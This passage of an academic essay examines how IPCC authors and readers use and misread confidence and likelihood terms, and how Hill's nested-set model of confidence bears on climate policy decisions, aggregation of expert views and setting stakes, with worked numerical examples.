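In 2017 Mach and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in the Summaries for Policymakers and chapter executive summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports. Authors used more of these terms in the Fifth report than in the Fourth and increasingly preferred confidence terms, and the Summaries for Policymakers had fewer findings with weak support. Author teams related confidence to likelihood in different ways, often without explaining how. Mach and colleagues attributed some of the differences to rather arbitrary preferences of working groups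 and disciplines.

Janzwood extended the count to three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5 °C of warming, land, and the ocean and frozen regions. The Summaries for Policymakers averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms per page in the Fourth Assessment and about 11 in the two 2019 reports. He also counted terms in the chapters and found that the same authors used the scales differently there than in the summaries.

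His interviews with authors help explain the inconsistency. Some treat the two scales as interchangeable, giving a likelihood when they have numbers and a confidence level when they don't. To them, "very high confidence" means roughly the same as "extremely likely". Others use likelihood for the output of a particular study or group of models, and confidence for their own judgment of the finding. For example, the IPCC states that Arctic sea ice has very likely shrunk in every month of the year since 1979. An author of the first kind means that this claim has at least a 90% chance of being true. An author of the second kind means that at least 90% of the observations or model runs show the decline, and still has to judge how far to trust them.

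Authors also told Janzwood that they were short of time, lacked effective oversight and treated uncertainty language as a low priority. Many were new to the work. In the report on 1.5 °C, 23% of the lead authors had not taken part in the Fourth, Fifth or Sixth Assessment, compared with 51% and 61% in the other two reports.

### A survey of IPCC authors

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed people who were working on the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports in 2018. They emailed the survey, and 346 people opened it, though fewer answered each question. Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 81% said they followed the 2010 guidance always or very often, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. One respondent wrote that evidence and agreement should stay separate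 because no single confidence statement can express both.

The survey asked respondents to assign a confidence level to seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. On average, the confidence they assigned rose with both evidence and agreement, as the guidance intends, and slightly more with evidence. But for weak evidence with low agreement, where the guidance tells authors to report only the evidence and agreement ratings, 88% of respondents assigned a confidence level.

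Respondents also gave the probability range that they thought best represented a likelihood term combined with a confidence level. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it lay entirely within the IPCC's range:

| Finding | Share of answers within the IPCC's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
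| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The test is strict enough that an answer of 60–80% for "likely" fails, even though the IPCC calls its boundaries fuzzy. But fuzzy boundaries can't explain all the wrong answers. The average range given for "very unlikely" was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 10 for the IPCC's range. Among the 111 respondents from a single discipline, 29% gave no correct range in any of eight questions.

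With medium confidence, the ranges became wider and moved towards 50%. Kause and colleagues think this conflicts with the trade-off that Bradley, Helgeson and Hill describe, in which widening a range increases confidence in it. The two claims seem compatible. Bradley and colleagues widen the claim while keeping the evidence the same, whereas the survey kept the likelihood term the same and lowered the confidence level, which suggests weaker evidence and so makes wider ranges reasonable. The result does count against the protocol for building nested sets, which gives "very unlikely" a ceiling of 10% at any confidence level, because many IPCC authors apparently don't read the term that way.

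### What readers take from the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his co-workers asked members of the public in several countries to put numbers on the likelihood terms in IPCC reports. According to Kause and colleagues, this research found that readers disagree about what terms such as "likely" mean, disagree more when the term appears in an IPCC sentence than when it stands alone, and tend to interpret terms to fit their existing beliefs. Readers also give probabilities closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intends. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduces these problems. Even specialists can get the ranges wrong. Kause and colleagues at one point give "very likely" as 66–100%, which is the IPCC's range for "likely", and at another give "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10%, which is its range for "very unlikely".

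Mastrandrea and colleagues warned authors in 2010 that readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are. A planner who does this while using Hill's model counts severity more than once, because the worst outcome already affects both the expected utility and the set of probabilities she must use.

Newer research looks at what readers infer from a term besides a number. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, six of them with between 301 and 873 participants each. The first randomly assigned people to one of four phrases, two negative ("unlikely" and "the likelihood is low") and two positive ("there is a small probability" and "there is a small possibility"). People interpreted the four phrases as similar probabilities, on average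 between 15% and 19%, and at least 93% of the answers for each phrase were within the IPCC's range for "unlikely".

The participants also completed a sentence about sea-level rise, using a graph of the IPCC's 2013 projections. Of those asked to name an "unlikely" rise, 61% chose a value outside the projected range, compared with 23% of those whose sentence began "there is a small possibility". The gap was wider in the second experiment, which had a simpler graph and 481 participants. Among the 418 who showed they could read the graph correctly, the shares were 61% and 8%, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the difference.

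The wording also affected how much agreement people perceived among scientists. In one task, participants imagined a television discussion in which a climate scientist used one of the phrases, and judged whether she agreed with the others. They saw less agreement when she used a negative phrase. The IPCC reports agreement through the confidence term, not the likelihood term, so a reader may wrongly take "very unlikely (high confidence)" to mean that scientists dispute the claim.

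The participants were members of the British public, and in the fifth experiment 76% had never heard of the IPCC. Government analysts who use the reports regularly may do better, though IPCC authors' answers in the survey by Kause and colleagues are not encouraging.

### What each misuse does to the sets

These habits leave traces in a report, and they distort the nested sets in different directions:

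| Misuse | How it shows in a report | Effect on the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Authors use a confidence term in place of a probability | The finding has a confidence level and no likelihood, although the chapter contains numbers | The analyst can't use the finding, so the sets are too wide |
| Authors pass on a model's output without judging the model | The likelihood comes straight from one study or group of models, and has no confidence term | The analyst enters it as high confidence, so the high set and those inside it are too narrow |
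| Authors mark down both terms for the same weakness | The likelihood is weaker than the cited studies imply, and the confidence is medium or low | The set at that level is too wide |
| Authors widen the meaning of a likelihood term when confidence is medium | The chapter gives a broader range than the term in the summary | The medium set is too narrow |
| Chapters have different standards for "high" | Similar evidence and agreement ratings lead to different confidence levels | The high set is too narrow if one chapter is lenient |
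| Authors leave weakly supported findings out of the summary | Low-confidence findings appear only in the chapters | The sets for low and medium confidence are the same |
| Readers pull probabilities towards 50% | The report gives words without numbers | The reader's sets are too wide |
| Readers hear "unlikely" as a sign of dispute | The report uses negative terms for improbable outcomes | The reader treats the finding as less certain, so her high set is too wide |

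Errors of this size can change a decision. Suppose the planner's sturdy plan is worth 88, and her cheap plan is still worth either 100 or nothing. If "very unlikely (medium confidence)" means at most 10%, the cheap plan is worth at least 90 on average, and she builds it. If the authors meant a range of 0–16%, as wide as the average answer in the survey, the cheap plan could be worth as little as 84 on average, and she should build the sturdy one.

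Some of the errors widen the sets and others narrow them, so she can't protect herself by adding a standard margin to every finding. She has to read the traceable accounts for the few findings that her decision depends on. Readers' errors are easier to prevent. An analyst who works from the IPCC's numerical ranges avoids the errors in the last two rows of the table, and authors can help other readers by printing the range beside the term in a summary. Authors can also avoid the negative term by rephrasing a finding, for example from "very unlikely above 6 °C" to "very likely no more than 6 °C".

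### Making the guidance easier to apply

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report reproduces a diagram from Mach and colleagues that shows authors the steps for evaluating a finding. The diagram may help newcomers, but authors still have to make every judgement themselves.

Miersch and colleagues go further for one kind of evidence, quantitative studies of how climate policies have performed. They criticise confidence statements for often relying on expert judgement that others can't replicate. In their framework, authors would derive the confidence level from systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a question by a fixed method. Where no such review exists, authors would follow intermediate steps. Two teams with the same review should then reach similar levels more often, which would address much of the problem in the fifth row of the table within this field. The framework wouldn't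 establish that "high confidence" in the effect of a carbon tax matches "high confidence" in climate sensitivity, because evidence on climate sensitivity comes in a different form.

Hill has a web tool that builds nested sets from a list of graded findings and detects contradictions among them. It could catch some errors before publication, but a chapter with consistently lenient grades would pass because its findings don't contradict one another.

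### A common scale for confidence

The deeper difficulty is that confidence levels only rank findings. Two authors can each truthfully say which of their findings they are more confident in, yet mean different things by "high". In *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, Hill calls this a calibration problem and finds it both at the IPCC and in two American intelligence bodies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, which also attach verbal confidence levels to their assessments. A government that reads "high confidence" in a climate report and in an intelligence report therefore does not know whether the words set the same standard in both.

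Hill adapts his solution from ordinary probability. Two people can check that they mean the same thing by "25%" by seeing whether both consider an event they call 25% likely exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 15 blue ones. The urn provides a shared standard because everyone who knows its contents should assign the same probability to that draw.

A scale for comparing what people mean by confidence terms needs steps that differ only in the weight of evidence. Hill uses an urn of 20 balls, each red or blue, in unknown proportions. Someone has drawn a ball an even number of times, replacing it each time, and exactly half of the draws were red. The number of draws changes from step to step, but the judgement is always that the next ball has at least a 40% probability of being red. Hill assumes that rational people who know only these facts about an urn will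 be more confident in the judgement when there are more draws. He regards this assumption as a version of Lewis's Principal Principle for weight of evidence.

An interviewer could use the scale to elicit an author's confidence as follows:

1. The author states a finding, such as "the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C is at most 10%".
2. The interviewer describes the urn after 2 draws and asks whether she is more confident in the finding or in the judgement about the urn.
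3. If she is more confident in the finding, the interviewer raises the number of draws and asks again.
4. The number at which the urn judgement catches up with the finding marks her level of confidence.

If "high confidence" in a chapter on ice sheets corresponds to 10 draws, and so does "medium confidence" in the chapter on climate sensitivity, the analyst should put both findings at the same level of the chain. Authors only have to rank findings by confidence, which they can already do, without saying how much more confident they are in one than in another. A scale with a few marks would be enough for a report, and Hill offers a web tool for eliciting confidence in this way.

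His case for the scale is theoretical, and using it could be hard. Evidence from an urn varies only in the number of draws, but a climate literature also varies in the quality and diversity of its studies and in how far they agree. An author who judges forty uneven papers against an urn has to reduce all of this to one comparison, and two authors may do it differently. The survey respondent who refused to combine evidence and agreement would presumably object to this too.

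Hill also leaves open what makes one body of evidence weightier than another. He mentions that one could use the Bayesian probability that the judgement is true, starting from an equal probability for each possible mixture of balls. For his urn, this gives about 68% after 2 draws, 81% after 10 and more than 99% after 100. Using this probability would make all such scales comparable, but the confidence levels would again correspond to numerical probabilities, as they did before 2010.

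### Combining the rankings of several groups

Two groups using the same scale may still reach different nested sets when they review the same question. An assessment body needs a way to combine these sets into a single chain for the planner.

The usual method, linear pooling, is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, shows its weaknesses with a central bank committee of two economists. Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate. They are considering an interest rate rise and will approve it only if it has a limited effect on both sectors. Their probabilities of a limited effect, with the average on the last line, are:

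| | Labour market | Real estate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Equal-weight average | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Laura and Ray both put the probability of a limited effect on both sectors at 9%, so the average is 9% whatever weights the committee uses. But they agree by coincidence, since each is pessimistic about the sector that the other knows better. If the committee believed Laura about the labour market and Ray about real estate, the probability would be at least 80%. The same could happen in an IPCC chapter. Two research groups might both call an outcome very unlikely for incompatible reasons, and a team that looked only at their conclusions would rate the agreement as high.

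Hill combines the experts' nested sets instead of their single probabilities. The idea, as he put it in his 2025 seminar, is that people are less willing to compromise on beliefs they hold with more confidence. If two experts contradict each other, one or both can fall back on a larger set, which contains only the beliefs they hold more firmly, until their sets overlap. Hill calls the overlap a consensus. A rule *b* then gives each consensus a confidence level for the group, based on the levels that the experts used to reach it. In symbols,

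$$c(o)=\bigcup_{b(o_1,\dots,o_n)\,\le\, o}\ \bigcap_{i} c_i(o_i)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>)* is expert *i*'s set at confidence level *o<sub>i</sub>*. The intersection of the experts' sets is a consensus, and the group's set at level *o* is the union of all the consensuses that *b* places at that level or lower. The group therefore has high confidence in a judgement only if the judgement is true in every consensus that *b* places at the high level or lower.

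In an invented example, a chapter team and an outside panel have reviewed the same evidence and give these probabilities for a climate sensitivity above 6 °C:

| | Medium confidence | High confidence | Very high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter team | 0–5% | 0–15% | 0–100% |
| Outside panel | 8–20% | 4–30% | 0–100% |

Their medium-confidence ranges contradict each other. If the team keeps its medium range and the panel falls back on its high one, they overlap at 4–5%. If the panel keeps its medium range and the team falls back, they overlap at 8–15%. The group's range depends on how *b* treats such cases:

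| Rule for the group's confidence level | Group's range at high confidence |
|---|---|
| The higher of the two levels | 4–15% |
| The lower of the two levels | 0–30% |
| The average, numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 | 0–20% |
| The average, numbering the levels 1, 2 and 4 | 4–15% |

If the group uses the higher level, it keeps only the probabilities that both reviews allow at high confidence. If it uses the lower level, it keeps those that either review allows. If the sturdy plan is worth 82 and the planner needs high confidence, she builds the cheap plan under the first rule, because its worst case is 85. Under the second rule, the cheap plan's worst case is 70, so she builds the sturdy plan.

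The two averages differ only in the number assigned to "very high", which the IPCC's ranking doesn't determine. Averaging therefore has the same defect as the decision rules that need numerical weights. Taking the higher or the lower level needs only a ranking on a common scale, so either rule would suit the IPCC better. In Hill's theory, the preferences of the group's representative determine *b*. An assessment body would have to say which rule it used, because a policymaker can't tell from the combined range.

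The method can also reflect what each expert knows best. Laura's sets can be narrow for the labour market and wide for real estate, so she gives way sooner on real estate, and the reverse holds for Ray. Suppose each expert's view counts four times as much in their own field as the other's does, and their views on the combination count for nothing. In the simplest version of Hill's rule, the group's best estimate is then 74% for each sector, so the probability of a limited effect on both is at least 48%. Linear pooling can't do this because it gives each expert a single weight for all subjects. Hill shows that linear pooling is the special case of his approach in which experts are equally confident about everything they report. In an earlier version of the paper, *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, he also claimed that the combined beliefs are closer to the truth, in expectation, than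 linear averages, but he left this claim out of the abstract in 2026.

The rule doesn't solve the problem of partial evidence that Harris raised, because it can't produce a probability outside the experts' ranges. Each group has to consider all the evidence before anyone combines their sets, and has to report its range at several confidence levels.

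## Setting the stakes and the confidence a decision requires

After scientists agree on a chain of nested sets, a planner still has to decide which set to use. In Hill's model, the stakes and the cautiousness coefficient determine the choice, and a scientific report contains neither. Two planners who accept the same findings can therefore make opposite decisions.

### A policy that costs 50

Suppose a planner assigns hypothetical damages of 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 to the five ranges of climate sensitivity, from lowest to highest. She can either do nothing or adopt a policy that costs 50 and prevents all the damage.

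The policy costs 50 whatever the sensitivity turns out to be, so its expected loss is 50 under every distribution. The expected loss from doing nothing depends on the distribution, so she looks for the highest and lowest values in each set, using the findings from 2013:

1. *Highest at medium confidence.* The middle range must have at least 66%. She gives it no more than that, because the higher ranges do more damage. She puts the permitted 10% above 6 °C and the remaining 24% between 4.5 and 6 °C:

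$$0.66\times 30+0.24\times 60+0.10\times 100=19.8+14.4+10=44.2$$

2. *Lowest at medium confidence.* She again gives the middle range 66%, then puts the permitted 5% below 1 °C and the remaining 29% between 1 and 1.5 °C:

$$0.66\times 30+0.29\times 10+0.05\times 0=19.8+2.9=22.7$$

3. *Highest at high confidence.* The 10% ceiling no longer applies, so all of the remaining 34% can go above 6 °C:

$$0.66\times 30+0.34\times 100=19.8+34=53.8$$

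4. *Lowest at high confidence.* This is still 22.7, because the missing ceiling affected only the top range.
5. *Very high confidence.* No finding applies, so the expected damage can be anything from 0 to 100.

She then compares these figures with the policy's cost of 50:

| Confidence required | Expected damage if she does nothing | Maximin | Weighted average, ¾ on the worst case | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
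| Medium | 22.7–44.2 | Do nothing | Do nothing (38.8) | Do nothing |
| High | 22.7–53.8 | Adopt the policy | Do nothing (46.0) | No preference |
| Very high | 0–100 | Adopt the policy | Adopt the policy (75) | No preference |

At high confidence, the weighted average recommends the policy only if the weight α on the worst case satisfies

$$53.8\,\alpha+22.7\,(1-\alpha)\ge 50$$

which requires α to be at least 27.3/31.1, or about 0.88. Someone that pessimistic is close to using maximin anyway. At very high confidence, a weight of 0.5 is enough.

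The confidence level matters here only because it changes the ceiling on the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C. If that ceiling is *c*, the highest expected damage is 40.2 + 40*c* for any *c* up to 34%, which exceeds 50 when *c* is above 24.5%. Under maximin, the planner therefore only needs to know whether she can rely on a ceiling below about a quarter.

The Sixth Assessment's findings barely change this. As Hill lists them, climate sensitivity is virtually certain to be above 1.5 °C (high confidence), very likely to be below 5 °C (medium confidence), and likely to be between 2.5 and 4 °C. With the same damages, the highest expected damage is still 44.2 at medium confidence and 53.8 at high confidence. The lowest rises to 29.7, because at most 1% of the probability can now lie below 1.5 °C. The weight needed for the policy at high confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.84, but the maximin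 decisions stay the same.

### Measuring the stakes

The planner now has a verdict for each confidence level and has to choose which level to use. Hill's 2013 model measures an option's stakes by its worst possible outcome, which is a loss of 100 for doing nothing and 50 for the policy. Suppose her cautiousness coefficient allows medium confidence for possible losses up to 80 and requires high confidence for losses between 80 and 500. Doing nothing then requires high confidence. At that level its worst expected damage is 53.8, so she adopts the policy. If she had allowed medium confidence for losses up to 150, she would have done nothing.

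For this example, the worst outcome and Hill's alternatives to it give these figures:

| Measure of stakes | Doing nothing | The policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Loss of 100 | Loss of 50 |
| Best outcome | Loss of 0 | Loss of 50 |
| Gap between best and worst | 100 | 0 |
| Highest probability of losing more than 50, in the smallest set | 34% | 0% |
| Highest expected loss, counting only losses above 50, in the smallest set | 24.4 | 0 |
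| Worst outcome of any option on the menu | Loss of 100 | Loss of 100 |

The worst outcome is an easy measure of the stakes to explain, and it doesn't depend on any probability once the planner has decided which states are possible. But it treats a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance like one with an even chance. The two measures that use a threshold correct this, but they need probabilities before the planner knows which set of probabilities to use. Hill avoids this circularity by computing the measures from either the smallest or the largest set in the chain. The threshold measures also let beliefs influence the stakes, so a new finding about the top range could change how much confidence the planner needs in all the other ranges.

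Someone worried about missing an opportunity could sensibly measure the stakes by the best possible outcome, but Hill wonders whether such a person would be pessimistic enough to use maximin. He also notes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. A planner who can reverse a policy after ten years should count the loss over those ten years, while one who can't should count all of it.

### Who sets the stakes and the caution

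Bradley and colleagues say that the people affected by a decision, or their representatives, should set its stakes and the confidence it requires. How much is at stake and how cautious to be are value judgments, on which climate scientists have no special expertise. When a person decides for herself, both come from her own preferences. For climate policy, they should reflect the interests and attitudes of people in different places and times, including people not yet born. Bradley and colleagues call this difficult and don't offer a method.

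In an example from Hill, data on a nuclear reactor part give a failure probability of 0.0002 to 0.0005 at the 95% level of statistical confidence, and 0.00005 to 0.00065 at the 99% level. Someone choosing a technology for the reactor may insist on the 99% interval or an even wider one. Someone choosing a similar technology for a smelting plant, where a failure would do less harm, may accept the 95% interval. The statistician can give both people the same set of intervals and let each choose a confidence level.

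To compare two policymakers' caution, Hill starts with stakes so low that both prefer an uncertain option to a guaranteed one, then raises them. If both policymakers hold the same beliefs with the same confidence, the one who gives up the uncertain option first is more cautious. A similar exercise could help a government set its coefficient. An analyst could ask ministers how large a loss they would risk on a finding that scientists hold with medium confidence, then ask the same about high confidence. Ministers would find it hard to answer in the abstract, and might answer differently for floods and for crop failures. But the government would have to state in advance how cautious it is, and others could criticise that level of caution.

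### When authors choose the level

Scientists can set part of the caution without intending to. Suppose an author team accepts both of the statements that Bradley and colleagues used as an illustration, that the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C is below 10% (medium confidence) and that it is below 20% (high confidence). The team follows the usual practice and publishes only one. The planner's highest expected damage from doing nothing then depends on which one they chose:

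| Published ceiling on values above 6 °C | At medium confidence | At high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, medium confidence | 44.2 | 53.8 |
| 20%, high confidence | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Both | 44.2 | 48.2 |

A planner who needs high confidence adopts the policy if the team publishes only the first statement, but does nothing if the team publishes the second alone or both. The team's beliefs are the same in all three cases, so the planner's decision changes only because of what the team chose to report.

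This is why Bradley and colleagues see a value judgement in the choice, even when the team only wants to report the most informative statement it can. A reader who ignores the confidence term will use the published range, and so adopt a level of caution that nobody chose for her decision.

Under their proposal, policymakers would name the confidence levels they need before an assessment starts, so the assessment's authors would no longer make this choice. Ideally, the public or its representatives would have some influence on what policymakers request.

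The worked example suggests that, instead of asking for "high confidence" in general, the planner could ask whether the authors have high confidence that the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C is below 24.5%. A yes would settle her decision, and a no would also settle it if she uses maximin. The authors could answer without knowing the cost of the policy or her attitude to risk.

An early request also makes it harder for a government to pick the confidence level that favours the policy it already wanted. If the level were set after the results were known, then with the widest sets in this example, a minister who opposes the policy would say that medium confidence is enough, and one who supports it would insist on high confidence. Each could describe this as a general principle. Even with an early request, a minister who can guess the findings could still choose strategically.

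The main difficulty is that an assessment cycle lasts years, and many of the decisions the report will inform haven't come up when it starts. Policymakers could ask for levels that suit broad types of decision, but someone facing an unforeseen decision would still be limited to the levels in the report. Reporting at two levels would help that person more than a list of earlier requests would.

### Do beliefs change with the stakes?

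The evidence about climate sensitivity is the same whether the planner is designing a drain or a national energy system, so under standard decision theory she should use the same probabilities for both. Hill's governor appears to break this rule when he accepts an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the factory but won't use it for the modified maize, although the winds are the same.

Hill replies that the governor doesn't change his beliefs. The governor holds the estimate throughout, with limited confidence, but requires more confidence for the larger decision. Ann likewise believed that the probability of black was at least 0.25 but wouldn't risk $1 billion on it. Hill describes Bob, who would, as readier to take an "epistemic risk". This distinction between holding a belief and relying on it answers the charge of inconsistency, because the chain of sets stays fixed and only the planner's place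 in it changes.

Hill also describes an investor who puts money into a company with a controversial new vaccine but won't let his daughter have it. This example is weaker than the governor's because commercial success and the safety of one child are different outcomes, so an ordinary Bayesian could make both choices. That explanation doesn't apply to the governor, who faces the same uncertain event twice, with every result multiplied by a thousand.

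Hill defends his maxim with a more general principle, that tools should suit the task. A medium-sized hammer is right for breaking up a bookcase, and a wrecking ball for demolishing a building. Similarly, he thinks it is pedantic to demand great confidence for a trivial decision, and irresponsible to rely on hunches when many lives are at stake, if there is an alternative.

A Bayesian can accept the principle and still reject the maxim, because she thinks an important decision should use all the available information, even if some of it is weak. A planner who leaves out the medium-confidence ceiling of 10% and applies maximin evaluates doing nothing as if the probability of a sensitivity above 6 °C were 34%, which may not be any scientist's estimate. Hill's approach is more attractive when the high-confidence set contains judgements that experts have made than when it contains only what is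 left after a finding is excluded.

### Jumps between confidence levels

When a chain has only a few sets, a small change in the stakes can have a large effect. Suppose a planner accepts medium confidence when possible losses are at most 100. Her worst expected damage from doing nothing is 44.2, so she does nothing. A new study then raises the estimated damage from warming above 6 °C from 100 to 101. She now has to use the high-confidence set, which raises her worst expected damage to 54.1, and she adopts the policy. If she had kept the medium-confidence set, the study would have raised her worst expected damage by only 0.1.

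The problem is that the planner goes from favouring inaction by 5.8 to favouring the policy by 4.1 without ever being close to indifferent. A change of decision alone would not be a problem, since every rule has a point at which one option overtakes another.

Hill's continuity condition excludes such jumps because his sets grow gradually. In the example, the ceiling on the top range would rise smoothly from 10% to 34% as the stakes rose, and the planner would switch at 24.5%, where the two options are equally good. The IPCC doesn't publish these intermediate ceilings, and if she drew a straight line between the two published levels, she would be inventing beliefs that ought to come from scientists. She could ask experts for more levels, or examine the decision more carefully when she is near a boundary. With these damages, the choice between medium and high confidence matters only for policies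 that cost between 44.2 and 53.8.

### Changing the description

An interested party may try to change the stakes by describing the decision differently. *Confidence and decision* doesn't discuss this, but its formal results help with one kind of manipulation, changing the units or zero point of the utilities. Under Hill's theorem, a planner who does this must convert the cautiousness coefficient to match. Changing from dollars to euros then makes no difference, as long as she also converts the limits at which she demands more confidence.

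Changing how finely the outcomes are divided is harder to deal with. The damage of 100 above 6 °C might average two figures, 80 for sensitivities up to 8 °C and 200 for higher ones. Listing these separately doubles the worst outcome. In Hill's framework, an outcome can itself be a lottery with known odds, and the measure of stakes then uses its average instead of its worst result. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, averaging over the uncertainties whose odds the planner knows and listing the others separately. Nobody knows the odds for damage above 6 °C, so the longer list represents the uncertainty more honestly, even though it raises the stakes.

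Measuring the stakes by the whole menu also lets someone change the planner's choice by adding an option she won't choose. Suppose the planner, who allows medium confidence for losses up to 80, is also considering a partial policy that costs 25 and halves all damage. Its worst outcome is a loss of 75. Its highest expected loss is 25 + 22.1 = 47.1 at medium confidence and 25 + 26.9 = 51.9 at high confidence, while the full policy costs 50. If the menu has only these two policies, its worst outcome is 75, so she uses medium confidence and chooses the partial policy. If someone adds doing nothing, the worst outcome rises to 100, so she uses high confidence and chooses the full policy.

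Measuring the stakes for each option separately prevents this. The partial policy then always has stakes of 75, and it wins whether or not the extra option is available. It is odd that the planner then judges two options in the same decision by different sets of probabilities, but that seems a smaller problem than letting anyone who can add an option influence the result.

### Deferring the decision

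Maximin always ranks the options, even when the planner has little confidence in anything relevant. Hill has also developed a version that can leave them unranked. It applies the unanimity rule to the set that the stakes require, and it assigns stakes to each pair of options. In symbols, option *f* is better than option *g* if

$$EU_p(f)>EU_p(g)\quad\text{for every } p\in D\big((f,g)\big)$$

In a 2016 presentation, Hill sums up this version as advising people to defer when their confidence doesn't match the importance of the decision. He calls deferral one interpretation of having no preference, so the rule doesn't commit anyone to deferring.

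The presentation opens with a region that can build defences against either floods or droughts. Either defence is worth 100 if the matching hazard occurs and 0 if the other does. Hill asks whether the audience would rather make this decision in 1946 or in 2016. In 1946, records of past weather were presumably a better guide to the future. Suppose the range held with sufficient confidence for the probability of floods was 55–65% in 1946 and 40–75% in 2016. In 1946, flood defence is better at every probability in the range. In 2016, it is better at some and worse at others, so the region has no preference and may look for more evidence.

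In this version, higher stakes can leave the planner without a preference but can't reverse the one she had. At medium confidence, she prefers doing nothing. At high confidence, the expected damage ranges from 22.7 to 53.8. Because that range includes values above and below 50, she has no preference, whereas under maximin she would have switched to the policy.

Deferral works best when waiting does little harm and is likely to produce evidence. In climate policy, emissions usually continue during the wait, so a planner who defers gets much the same damage as one who does nothing. A government that uses this version needs a further rule for what to do while it waits, and that rule may in practice determine the policy.

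### Small decisions that add up

A planner who needs little confidence for small decisions could make many of them and end up with a large risk that she would have refused as a single decision. In an example Hill discusses, an urn contains only black and white balls, and 15 draws have produced 9 black and 6 white. A bet on the next ball wins 15 if it is black and loses 10 if it is white, which is favourable if the probability of black is above 40%. If a person keeps accepting copies of this bet until she has 100,000, she stands to win 1.5 million or lose 1 million on a single ball.

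Under ordinary transitivity, if she prefers each extra copy to stopping, she must also prefer the huge bet to no bet. Hill's deferral version lets her prefer each extra copy and still have no preference between the huge bet and no bet, because the direct comparison has higher stakes. If she does have a preference there, it must agree with her preferences about the extra copies.

This shows that her preferences are coherent, because she never prefers no bet to the huge one, but it doesn't stop her from accepting the copies one at a time. To avoid that, she has to measure the stakes by everything she already holds. Suppose she uses maximin, and the lowest probability of black in her set is 0.45 for possible losses up to 10,000 and 0.35 beyond that. Each copy then adds 1.25 to the value of her position until the possible loss reaches 10,000. With 1,000 copies, her position is worth 1,000 × (0.45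 × 15 − 0.55 × 10) = 1,250. One more copy takes the possible loss over 10,000 and makes the position worth about −1,251, so she stops at 1,000.

Many public decisions have this structure. A ministry that approves power stations one at a time may judge each by a medium-confidence set, because no single station changes the climate much. But the risks from the stations all depend on the same climate sensitivity, so they don't average out as the risks from separate house fires do. The ministry should therefore set the stakes for the whole programme. The 2016 presentation allows this because stakes can belong to a context as well as to an act or a menu, but no formula determines where a programme begins and ends.

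### Changing plans over time

Stakes can also change between making a plan and carrying it out. Hill's governor uses his wide set whenever he could lose more than $10 million. He values the small bet on the urn at −$100 under that set and at $9,989.90 under his narrow one.

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the governor loses $20 million for unrelated reasons. If it lands tails, he can take the small bet. Before the toss, he could lose $20 million, so he uses the wide set. Under that set, planning to take the bet lowers the value of his plan by $50, because he would take it only half the time. He therefore pays $40 for a contract that forbids him to take it. The coin lands tails. He can now lose only $1 million, so he uses the narrow set, finds the bet attractive and pays $1,000 to cancel the contract. He has spent $1,040 to get a bet he could have had for free,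 even though he learned nothing new about the urn.

Bayesians use examples of this kind against many rules that depart from expected utility. Hill mentions two familiar defences, and his approach has a version for each. The deferral version keeps the independence axiom but gives up completeness, the requirement that a person be able to rank any two options. The maximin version gives up independence instead.

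The deferral version handles this example well. Before the toss, the bet is worth $9,998.99 under the distributions in the wide set with only one red ball, and −$100 under those with 10,000 red balls. The governor therefore has no preference for the contract, and he doesn't buy it if he pays only for things he prefers. Under maximin, he declines to sign only if he foresees that he would cancel the contract after tails. A government can't rely on such foresight when a different minister will be in office after the toss.

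### When the required set contains almost no information

If the planner requires very high confidence, the 2013 findings rule out no probability distribution, and the highest expected damage from doing nothing is 100. Under maximin, she would adopt a policy costing 99 as readily as one costing 50. Her decision depends on a distribution that puts all the probability above 6 °C, although the IPCC considers such values very unlikely.

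This kind of caution can also lead the planner to refuse a precaution because she can't rule out that it will be useless. Suppose the policy could fail completely and nobody has very high confidence in any limit on the chance of failure. Its worst case is then a loss of 150, the cost of 50 plus the full damage of 100. Doing nothing has a worst case of 100, so maximin now rejects the policy.

Hill usually answers the charge of excessive caution by saying that his model demands wide sets only for important decisions. That doesn't help the planner, whose decision is important. His condition that people should avoid relying on hunches "if avoidable" is more useful. If scientists have very high confidence in nothing that bears on her decision, she can avoid relying on weaker judgements only by considering the worst outcomes alone.

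The model requires each set in her chain to go with some level of stakes, but she can reserve very high confidence for losses larger than any she expects to face. The weighted average also softens the result, though with a weight of more than half on the worst case, the policy that can't fail still ranks first. Her best protection is to look at the set before she commits to a confidence level. If the set excludes nothing relevant, she can ask the authors whether they have any judgement at that level, since the report may lack one only because nobody asked.

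## Applying the method to hurricane insurance and sea-level planning

Few people have applied the whole procedure to a practical decision. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, carried out every step for an insurer pricing hurricane cover, though with invented model outputs. Sea-level planners use projections that the IPCC separated by confidence, and some of their guidance resembles Hill's rule, but it has no cautiousness coefficient or expected utilities. The climate policy part of Hill's 2025 seminar stops at nested sets for climate sensitivity and doesn't work through a decision.

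### Thirteen models of the same hurricanes

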